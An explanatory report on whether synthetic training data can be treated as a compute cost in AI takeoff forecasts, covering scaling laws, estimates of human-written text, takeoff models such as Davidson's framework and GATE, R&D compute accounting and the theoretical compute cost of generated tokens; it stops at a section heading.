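# Synthetic Data as a Compute Cost in Models of AI Takeoff

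## What is the claim that data reduces to compute?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a small share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it, and beyond. Forecasters often estimate its length with small mathematical models, and many of these use computing power, adjusted for how well the software uses it, as their main input. But language models also need training data, most of which has so far been text that people wrote. The supply of that text is limited, so a forecast that leaves it out may predict too fast a takeoff. A common reply is that AI systems can now write and check training data themselves, so a developer who is short of data can use computing power to make more. If that is right, forecasters can treat a data shortage as a need for more computing power, without adding data as a separate input.

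### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about 0.8 words. Researchers call computing power "compute" and count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them.

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a programming job, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable.

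"Data" means different things in pretraining and RL. In pretraining it is the text. In RL it is a supply of tasks with some way of scoring them, plus the model's own attempts. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, includes an estimate for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By that estimate, R1's reasoning training started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts at them. That is on the order of a hundred thousand generated tokens for each human-written one, so compute already supplies nearly all the tokens in this kind of training.

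### Why bigger models need more text

The standard rule for splitting a fixed pretraining compute budget between model size and training text comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so doubling one means doubling the other. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

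The mathematics is short. The model's prediction error, or loss, closely fits the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E an error that no amount of scaling removes. The A term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the B term is the penalty for too little text. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is C ≈ 6ND, and on a fixed budget a larger N means a smaller D. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) contains the full derivation of the best split. Because α and β come out nearly equal in practice, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as budgets grow. With α and β at about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, it works out at (B/A)^(1/α), or roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

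Substituting D = 20N into the formula for compute gives C ≈ 0.3 × D², so text has to grow as the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute requires ten times the text.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work suggesting that the optimal ratio is lower when the text is better. Developers also deliberately train on more than 20 tokens per parameter when they want a small model that is cheap to run, and doing so uses up the available text sooner. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, based on the figure in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

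The formula also shows the effect of a data shortage. If D is fixed at all the text that exists and N grows as large as the budget allows, the A term shrinks towards zero but the B term stays the same. Extra compute then lowers the loss by less and less, and the loss never falls below E + B/D^β. Training in this position is data-bound, meaning that it is limited by the supply of human-written data rather than by compute.

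### How much human text there is

Most of this debate rests on an estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). The paper multiplies the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, then converts the total to tokens at roughly 4 bytes per token. After accounting for the uncertainty in each factor, it estimates that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens, though its evidence is consistent with anything from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

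Much of that text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting the model much. They also estimated that training on the same text several times could increase the effective stock by up to fivefold. Together, these adjustments gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion in Epoch AI's summary of the paper. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

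A second forecast from 2024 used these numbers. Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, and treated data as one of four possible obstacles, along with power, chips and communication delays. The report's section on data puts the indexed web at 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times the largest known training set at the time. (Its introduction has 500 trillion *words*, which is probably a slip, since the token figure matches the earlier estimate.) Training a model 30 times larger on 30 times the text takes 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP (GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵). At fourfold growth a year, developers would reach that level in about five years.

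Epoch AI then added images, video, repeated training on the same data and the growth of the web, and estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens would be available by 2030. That would support training runs of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. The token estimate spans a factor of fifty, so it is an imprecise forecast, and its upper end depends on generous assumptions. To illustrate how one could reach it, Epoch AI supposed that six quadrillion tokens of text and imagery would double by 2030, that 80% would be discarded for low quality, and that the rest would be used ten times each, so nine in ten of the 20 quadrillion tokens would be repeats.

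Later estimates are close to those from 2024. *AI in 2030* puts the stock of public human text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, which the largest training runs could exhaust before 2030 on current trends. *A Stargate for Data*, a 2026 essay by willdepue, again estimates about 300 trillion useful tokens. Willdepue thinks AI companies are already leaving the period in which compute was the only limit.

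In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages and, after correcting for the errors of AI-text detectors, estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They estimate that this share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Most of the rise came from rarely linked sites, such as those of small businesses, while the share on the most central domains was about 12%. The web's growth therefore now overstates the growth of human-written text, though by less on the most central domains.

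### Capability as a function of one input

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In the single-input picture, an AI system's capability depends on effective compute and nothing else:

capability = f(S × C)

with C for physical compute and S for software efficiency. Ten times the chips and ten times the software efficiency have the same effect. Data does not appear, and the unstated assumption is that anyone with enough compute will find enough to feed it. How far particular takeoff models rely on this differs from model to model.

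Epoch AI defended this view in 2025, arguing that compute limits progress more than data does. Its reasons were that existing text and other media would last at least a few more years, and that reasoning training increasingly uses compute to generate its own data.

The worry is greatest for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving AI software while the stock of chips grows slowly. If S rises a hundredfold and the new software is exactly equivalent to a hundred times as many chips, the Chinchilla rule implies training on ten times as much text, which is more than exists.

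One proposed way around a data bottleneck is to need less data. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that software progress consists of getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so the explosion does not require ever larger datasets. willdepue doubts this because fundamental advances in data efficiency come slowly and unpredictably, while today's data-intensive methods work. The claim that data reduces to compute is about making more data rather than needing less, so someone could accept it and reject Davidson's argument, or the reverse.

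### The reduction argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Models can produce training data.
2. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so developers can buy quality by generating many answers and keeping the good ones.
3. The price of each useful item, in compute, is finite and roughly stable.
4. Therefore data is a compute cost.

Synthetic data is training data written by a model, and it already ranges from rephrased web pages to solved problems. Volume is not an obstacle, since OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, which Villalobos and colleagues calculate as 36.5 trillion words a year. The claim that data reduces to compute also requires that synthetic data teach the next model something, and that it keep doing so when models train on the output of earlier models. Testing the claim therefore means asking whether filtering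 keeps synthetic data from degrading, and which data no amount of generation can supply.

The claim depends mostly on the checking step. A generator, the model that writes the data, produces many candidates, and a verifier, such as a set of software tests, a proof checker or another model, selects which ones to keep. If one candidate in fifty is correct and the verifier is reliable, the kept data is as good as if the generator were always right, but the developer uses compute for fifty attempts per item. Epoch AI extends the idea beyond code and mathematics, on the grounds that reviewing a research paper is usually easier than writing one. That extension is weaker, since a reviewer can be fooled in ways that a software test mostly can't. Developers rely on verifiers most for RL practice tasks and environments, so this step is tested most directly there.

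The claim that data reduces to compute assumes that the amount of generation compute needed for a given amount of useful training signal stays stable. Generation compute is what a developer uses to produce, check and discard data, as distinct from the training compute that updates the weights. If generation always takes about as much compute as training, which is where Epoch AI's own rough calculation comes out, every training run needs twice as much compute in total. With compute budgets growing fourfold a year, that sets the trend back once, by six months. If the ratio rises as models improve, the delay keeps growing, and data is effectively a second input. The evidence on this assumption includes the theoretical compute needed per useful token, the compute used in large rephrasing projects, and the limits on stretching a fixed stock of human text.

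If data reduces to compute, the next question is whether takeoff models, and the compute figures behind them, already include the compute used to generate data. If they don't, the question is how that extra compute would affect the speed of takeoff.

Epoch AI concluded only that data might not limit scaling if high-quality synthetic data proves possible across a wide range of fields, because "more could be generated on demand by spending enough compute". Its researchers called this condition plausible but uncertain. They warned that heavy reliance on synthetic data might cause model collapse, in which capabilities stagnate or degenerate, and that returns to extra generation may flatten where verification is imperfect, typically once a developer has used ten to a hundred times more compute on each output. They had not yet seen their proposed technique work at scale in the pretraining of a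 leading model. They described the evidence as mixed and left synthetic data out of their estimates, including the figure of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens.

By 2025, Epoch AI was reporting that the newest leading models were widely believed to make heavy use of synthetic data. It was still uncertain how broad or lasting the benefit would be, partly because a language model may only be able to generate data that reflects what it has already learned.

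### Quantity, quality and coverage

"More data" can mean three things, and the reduction argument does not treat them equally well. Davidson, who credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley, separates them as follows:

- Quantity is more of the kind of data a developer already has, such as more Wikipedia articles.
- Quality is data that teaches the same skills from better demonstrations, such as expert step-by-step solutions to difficult maths problems.
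- Coverage is data on knowledge or skills that the dataset lacks, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

The claim that data reduces to compute is strongest for the quantity of data. It holds for quality only to the extent that the verifier can tell good data from better data. It is weakest for coverage, because a generator can write little about a skill that was absent from its training data, and a model acting as judge may know no more than the generator does. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, makes this objection in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He argues that AI research itself depends on skills that people learn through experience and seldom write down, such as judging which experiments are worth running and managing enormous computing clusters, so much of the data for automating it does not exist yet.

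Game-playing systems offer a partial answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games in its training data. It could do that because the rules of a game determine exactly who has won.

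## How do takeoff models, and the compute figures behind them, count data?

Most takeoff models treat AI development as a whole roughly like chess or Go, where compute is enough, and their builders acknowledge this. It is harder to tell whether the compute figures used in the models already include the compute used to generate data. If they do, adding generation compute separately counts it twice; otherwise, the models leave out a use of compute that may be growing.

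### What the models leave out

Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, which Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, published in 2023, measures takeoff as the time between two kinds of AI. The first could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the second could readily automate all of them. Davidson estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train the second than the first. His best guess is 10,000 times more, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then simulates how quickly developers could cover that distance, using the product

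effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

which means that the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of three growth rates. Across many simulations with different inputs, the median takeoff lasted about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

None of the three terms represents data. Davidson lists this omission among the framework's limitations, writing that the framework includes software and compute "but not data/environments" (environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). He repeats the point in the slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*. When he adjusted the simulation results by eye to reach his personal forecast, he singled out two gaps, sudden jumps in progress and delays in deploying AI, but not the missing data.

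A rough calculation suggests the size of the omission. Davidson's median guess is that training AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Under the Chinchilla rule, C ≈ 0.3 × D², a run of that size would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ tokens. That is about 6,000 times the 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated as the effective stock of human text, and 90 times the top of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Even the AI at the start of takeoff, at 10³² FLOP, would need about 18 quadrillion tokens, close to the top of that range.

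Nobody expects a developer to train this way, but the framework has no term for how much the software improvements that reduce the need for FLOP also reduce the need for text.

Data can also enter the framework through the software term. Davidson represents every kind of algorithmic progress as more effective compute per physical FLOP, so a cleaner dataset that reaches the same capability with fewer FLOP would look like a better algorithm. On that reading, the framework includes data, with the assumption that it keeps improving along with everything else in "software". In the slides, Davidson estimates that effective compute would grow by about 1.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year during takeoff. Better algorithms would contribute 0.8 of that, up from 0.4 a year over the previous decade. If some of the past 0.4 came from finding better text on the web, doubling that rate requires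 either much more good text or a way to make it.

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger model that follows investment in chips and research through to automation and economic growth. It again measures AI progress by effective compute, which it calls a sufficient statistic for AI capabilities, meaning that the other inputs add little information once effective compute is known. Its evidence is that scaling laws predict performance well from compute, and that few other factors forecast progress as accurately. It acknowledges that this approach omits data availability.

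Later they discuss the omission under its own heading, "Failure to incorporate data production". They warn that the model may predict automation too early if data becomes scarce while compute is abundant. They think the risk is greatest for complex tasks that involve the physical world, where collecting data can be especially expensive. They suggest adding data as a complementary input in future versions.

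Two inputs are complements when more of one is worth little without more of the other. That is a different position from the claim that data reduces to compute, in which a developer can always turn one into the other. It is possible to write both down in a single formula. Let a developer divide its compute C into training compute T and generation compute G, so that C = T + G. Then

capability = f(S × T, H + v × G/p)

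where H is the stock of human-written tokens, p is the compute needed to produce one synthetic token, and v is its replacement value, the number of fresh human tokens that it stands in for. If v stays well above zero and p stays low, a developer short of data moves some chips from T to G and carries on. If v falls towards zero, G buys nothing and data is a separate input that compute can't replace. Neither Davidson's framework nor GATE has a version of the second term, so neither can show the difference.

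GATE's definition of training also leaves it unclear whether training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. In a footnote, Erdil and colleagues list synthetic data generation as a phase of modern training, along with pretraining and RL from human feedback. They use the list to justify a simplification, in which the compute behind the largest model grows continuously instead of in separate runs. Taken literally, the footnote means that GATE's training compute already includes generation compute. But this reading is only consistent if the real-world figures used to set GATE's starting values include it too.

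The model lets extra run-time compute substitute for training compute in one way. On one setting of this trade-off, a system given 100 times more compute per task can perform like one trained with about ten times more compute. Erdil and colleagues apply this to deployed systems working on hard tasks. A developer could also save the better answers and train the next model on them. The reduction argument relies on this step, but the trade-off doesn't include it.

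The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival and consequences of advanced AI, published a newer model, the *AI Futures Model*, in 2025. The group traces its approach to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of the compute needed to train something like a human brain. It describes Davidson's framework and GATE as extensions of Cotra's method in which research inputs depend on the share of tasks automated, "experiment compute" for trying out ideas, and "automation compute" for running AI workers. That description has no data term and no third category of compute for generating data. A third category would have to take chips from the other two, so generating data would slow research directly as well as through training.

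### An exchange about data quality

Trent Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's framework in 2023 and published his criticisms with Davidson's encouragement. His first argument for later timelines was that the formula for effective compute has no term for the quality of the training data or for continued access to it. He worried that future models would learn from the mistakes of earlier ones as AI-written text spread across the web. He also thought copyright lawsuits might stop developers from using some of their datasets, and perhaps from using models already trained on them. In his view, such problems could delay automation by years.

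Davidson agreed about the direction but said that synthetic data might eventually be of higher quality than random internet text, in which case more of it would help. Kannegieter replied that each synthetic item would first have to represent the real world accurately, and the collection as a whole would have to keep the distribution of the real data.

Kannegieter and Davidson were partly talking about different things. Kannegieter's main example was AI text that ends up in a web crawl unlabelled and unchecked, while Davidson's reply applies to data that a developer generates on purpose and filters. A good verifier can enforce the first of Kannegieter's conditions in fields where answers can be checked. It does much less for the second, because a verifier that checks items one at a time would pass a million correct solutions to the same easy problem.

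In the discussion, another participant argued that the real constraint was a lack of better algorithms, and that AI assistants would soon help researchers find methods that need far less data. Kannegieter accepted that such methods would solve much of the problem, but he thought the field was a major breakthrough or two away from them. He added that good data was already scarce for robotics and specialist knowledge.

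A data shortage could also delay takeoff but make it faster. If developers keep buying chips during the shortage and someone then finds a cheap way to generate the missing data, takeoff would start with more chips available than if data had never been short. Kannegieter's argument was about the date of takeoff, so even if he was right, takeoff wouldn't necessarily be slow.

### How much compute goes to the final run

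Published figures for "training compute" usually refer to the final training run of a released model. Developers rarely disclose how they use the rest of their compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split between final training runs and other R&D compute for three companies. One is OpenAI, whose 2024 spending on R&D compute Epoch AI had already estimated at about $5 billion. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

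Denain and Wu report the estimates in the first two columns of figures below. The third column, derived from them by subtraction and division, shows the most that data generation could have cost per dollar of final training, assuming all spending outside the final runs went to generation.

| Company and period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs | Ceiling on generation per $1 of final training |
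|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The real amounts are certainly lower than these ceilings, because the rest of the money also paid for experiments at various scales, basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu list synthetic data generation as part of this remainder but cannot separate it out.

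To get the shares for MiniMax and Z.ai, they took R&D spending from the listing documents and compared it with the cost of training the models that each company released about a quarter later. The documents give dollars, whereas Epoch AI's database of models gives FLOP, so they needed a conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and runs pretraining at 15% to 35% utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, for example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of these inputs to see how much the uncertainty in each affected the result.

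The resulting shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is too low, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but could not remove its research costs from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its R&D figure covers payments to outside computing providers but not spending on hardware it owns. It seems fairly safe to conclude that final runs take a minority of the budget at these companies, but with only three companies and wide error bars, the differences between them support few conclusions.

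The figures also treat two kinds of synthetic data differently. Denain and Wu define a final run as pretraining plus post-training, so it includes RL. They assume lower utilisation for RL because so much of it consists of generating attempts at tasks. The compute for those attempts is therefore part of the 9.6%. If the same company used a model to rewrite web pages before pretraining, that compute would be part of the other 90.4%. As developers move compute from pretraining to RL, the share of generation counted in the final run grows even if total generation does not.

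Forecasters have to guess what share of compute goes to generation alone, and one guess is about 20%. The three companies' figures don't support that guess, because they are equally consistent with 2% or 60%. The guess is also ambiguous, since 20% of all compute, including the chips that serve customers, is more than 20% of R&D compute.

Even if the 20% were right, it would be hard to convert into a generation ratio (generation compute divided by training compute). Suppose OpenAI spent 20% of its R&D compute budget on generation and 9.6% on final runs. The ratio is about 2.1 in dollars but lower in FLOP, because a dollar spent on a poorly utilised chip buys fewer operations. Denain and Wu's main text puts RL utilisation at 5% to 20%, while their appendix puts it at 1% to 10%. If generation achieves similar rates and the final run is mostly pretraining, the same spending gives a ratio of about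 0.9 at the middle of the first range and about 0.3 at the middle of the second.

### Whose compute is it?

A law that sets a threshold on training compute needs a rule about which FLOP to include. Recital 111 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, counts synthetic data generation towards a model's cumulative training compute, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. A recital explains how to read a law and does not create duties by itself. But the Act as adopted presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk and places extra duties on them, so the counting rule can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. For example, a developer that uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and the same again to generate the data is under the threshold if only the final run counts, but over it at 1.2 × 10²⁵ under the recital.

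Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data is straightforward when a developer makes the data with its own model for a single training run. It is harder when the generator is someone else's, or when it took far more compute to train than the model that learns from it.

Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a large-scale distillation campaign. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The chips that produced those exchanges were running Claude, so their work would not appear in the FLOP count of MiniMax's own training runs.

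The missing FLOP are probably few. Suppose each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens and the generator used a trillion parameters for each token (both are round numbers for illustration, since the real ones are unknown). Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of what training on it takes, so the whole set would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million (22.6% of $141 million), which at the prices above corresponds to a total on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the borrowed data would add less than 1%.

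MiniMax avoided the compute needed to train a model good enough to write that data. Whether to include this compute depends on the purpose of the count. For example, a generator might take 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then use 10²⁴ FLOP to write a dataset for a smaller model, whose own training takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if one counts only its training, 3 × 10²⁴ if one adds the generation, and about 10²⁶ if one also adds the generator's training.

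Erdil and colleagues distinguish fixed costs from variable costs. Training is a fixed cost, because a developer can copy and run the resulting weights as often as it likes without training again. Each use of the weights adds a variable cost. A rival deciding whether copying the smaller model is within its budget needs to count only the variable costs, because the generator already exists. An estimate of what it would take to reach the same capability from nothing also has to include the cost of training the generator.

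Adding the generator's full compute to every model that learned from it also inflates totals across models. Ten small models trained on its output would appear to have used 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute actually used. Denain and Wu avoid a similar mistake by counting a base model's training only once when a company releases both the base model and a fine-tuned version.

The developers who matter for a takeoff forecast are those at the frontier, who have no one else's stronger model to learn from. A leading developer can train a very large model, use it only to write data and checks for smaller ones, and never release it. The compute used to train the large model is then part of the compute needed to produce the data. In the accounts it would be part of the 90% outside the final runs of released models. Compute figures for small models that learned from larger ones are therefore a poor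 guide to the compute needed to advance the frontier.

### Better data inside "algorithmic progress"

Researchers estimate software progress by measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Erdil and colleagues collect three such estimates in an appendix to *GATE*. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for a given result on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled images, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for the same benchmark is more uncertain and centres on 9 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about 8 months, which means efficiency nearly tripled each year.

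The result, usually called "algorithmic progress", is the combined effect of everything that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute, including better training data. ImageNet comes with its own training images, so better data has less influence on the estimate. But each new language model is typically trained on its own mixture of web text, books, code and synthetic data, so comparing compute across models combines the effects of better methods and better text.

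According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most software progress might come from improvements in data quality, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. It also suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of algorithmic innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. Epoch AI says earlier research mostly didn't account for either effect.

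Epoch AI argues that some earlier analyses underestimated the pace of software progress, and that correcting them makes a software intelligence explosion look more likely. But scale-dependent innovations only help in large training runs. If the stock of chips grows slowly, AI researchers working on software may not be able to use them, which would make an explosion less likely.

Whether gains from better data can continue depends on where the data came from. Some takeoff models count all data improvements as "software" progress. Critics object that much recent progress came from using up a stock of existing text. The web and most books were already there, and developers needed only enough compute to train on them. More AI researchers can't find a second internet. On this view, part of the historical trend came from using up that stock, so anyone who extrapolates the trend is assuming that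 the stock is endless. This is a good objection to extrapolation, but it applies less to data that developers make or to better filtering of the data they have, because developers can keep doing both if they spend compute or pay human experts.

It is easy to leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, and distillation is the clearest example. Erdil and colleagues note that it lets developers reproduce the abilities of top models with much less compute, but contributes less to extending what AI can do. If the calculation counts only the smaller model's training compute, the reduction looks like an improvement in software, though some of the computation has only moved to the model that generates the data.

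Here is the arithmetic in a simple case. A developer needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of performance, using only human text. A year later it reaches the same level with a final run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so efficiency appears to have tripled. But the new run used synthetic data, and producing and checking that data took another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer has used 6 × 10²⁴ in total, and the true gain is 1.5 times. In general,

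true gain = measured gain × (1 + old generation ratio) ÷ (1 + new generation ratio)

and here that is 3 × 1 ÷ 2. At a new generation ratio of 2 the true gain would be 1, which means no improvement at all, only a shift of FLOP from one account to another.

The adjustment is smaller when several models share the data. If five training runs of the same size use it, each accounts for a fifth of the generation compute, and the gain rises to 3 ÷ 1.2, or 2.5 times. The adjustment can also raise the gain above what the final runs suggest. If a developer's generation ratio falls from 2 to 1, perhaps because its generator gets more answers right the first time, its gain is 1.5 times the one its final runs suggest.

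This formula doesn't correct for gains from data that people wrote, such as worked solutions by mathematicians. The extra cost of that data is in wages, which FLOP counts don't include.

The true efficiency gain falls short of the measured gain only while the generation ratio is rising. If the ratio stays at 1 the following year and measured efficiency triples again, the true gain that year is also threefold. For the true gain to stay at 1.5 times a year while measured efficiency triples, one plus the ratio has to double annually, taking the ratio from 1 to 3 to 7. Effective compute per chip would then double about every 20 months, compared with under eight months when only the final run is counted.

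## How much compute should a useful synthetic token cost in theory?

Whether measured software progress overstates the true gain depends on the generation ratio, which a developer can estimate from a few quantities before generating anything. Epoch AI worked through one case in 2024. The general formula below and the resulting growth rates are this report's own extensions of that case.

### Deriving the ratio

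Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generator. Training on it takes about 6 per parameter of the new model, because training adds a backward pass that computes how to adjust each weight. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) uses these approximations to count eight FLOP per parameter for each token that a model generates and then trains on. If the generator and the trained model are the same size and the developer wastes nothing, the generation ratio is 2/6, or a third.

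In practice several things push the ratio away from a third:

- The generator may do more work than one pass per token, for instance by reasoning at length before it writes the final text. Call this multiple m.
- The developer may throw some of the output away. With an acceptance rate of a, it has to generate 1/a tokens for each one it keeps.
- Models may train on the same token u times, because a developer repeats the data or trains several models on it.
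- The generator, with Ng parameters, may be larger or smaller than the trained model, with Nt.

Generating one kept token then takes 2 × m × Ng/a FLOP, and training on it u times takes 6 × u × Nt. Dividing one by the other gives

generation ratio = m × Ng / (3 × a × u × Nt)

The multiple m counts reasoning only if the developer discards it. If the new model also trains on the reasoning, those tokens add to training compute, and m falls back towards 1. m can also include the compute used by a verifier model. A developer that generates ten drafts and keeps the best can count the other nine in m or in a, but not both.

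The factor u matters most for data that many models share. *It's All Training* (2026), a recipe for training small models entirely on synthetic text, divides the cost of its dataset among four models.

The figure of six is also approximate. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured about 8.3 FLOP per parameter per token in its pretraining runs, mainly because the runs recomputed intermediate results to save memory. Using 8.3 would lower the generation ratio by 28%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in m and a.

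### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI imagined a developer that has a frontier model with N parameters and wants to train a successor with ten times as much compute, using synthetic data in place of human text. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows as the square of model size, so the successor has √10 times as many parameters, or about 3.2 times. Training it on one token takes 6 × √10 × N, or about 19N FLOP.
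2. The data has to be as good as the output of a model trained with ten times more compute. Epoch AI's earlier work had found that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, improved results as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, and took ten times the inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model). So the old model reasons its way to each token at ten times the usual cost, which takes 10 × 2N, or 20N FLOP.
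3. The ratio is 20N to 19N. Exactly, it is √10/3, or about 1.05.

Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, so total compute doubles. Since N cancels out, the ratio is the same for a tenfold step from a model of any size. Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative. It is also low compared with game-playing systems, since DeepMind reportedly used about 100 times more compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero than to train the model.

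### The price of better output

The estimate depends heavily on the idea that ten times the inference compute is worth ten times the training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the same unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra training compute that would improve a model as much as a given technique does.

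In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) expected that in most language tasks a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Epoch AI's ten-for-ten exchange is the low end of that range. At the high end, m is 100 and the generation ratio is about 10.5. They could not estimate the exchange for chain of thought, partly because they found little data on how its benefits scale and partly because models mostly either used it or didn't.

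Villalobos and Atkinson found that developers can trade inference compute for training compute over a much wider range in tasks where checking an answer takes little compute, such as writing code that has to pass tests. There a developer might reduce training compute by three orders of magnitude by increasing inference compute by six. The formula gives a ratio of about 10,500 for this trade (a million divided by 3 × √1,000). At that ratio, a developer would have enough compute to generate a few excellent examples, but not a pretraining corpus. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the result because they had extrapolated over twice the range of their data.

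More recent evidence puts m somewhat above 10. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens to reach the score that models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. The post gives this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. If m is between 14 and 25, the generation ratio is 1.5 to 2.6.

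Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a higher figure. It estimates that reasoning improved performance on maths and science benchmarks by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, with a plausible range from no gain to a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. That is 20 to 60 times as many tokens for a tenfold gain, or a ratio of roughly 2 to 6. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, reasoning gave essentially no improvement, so no value of m would have been enough.

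The cost of reaching a given level of capability has also been falling, by very roughly five to ten times a year according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December. A developer who wants data of last year's quality benefits from this. But a developer at the frontier needs data better than its best model writes by default, and the extra compute needed depends on how much the newest models gain from longer reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla found no consistent trend in the gain per extra token between 2024 and 2025, although newer models could usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off. This suggests that m at the frontier has stayed roughly the same.

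### From better answers to better training data

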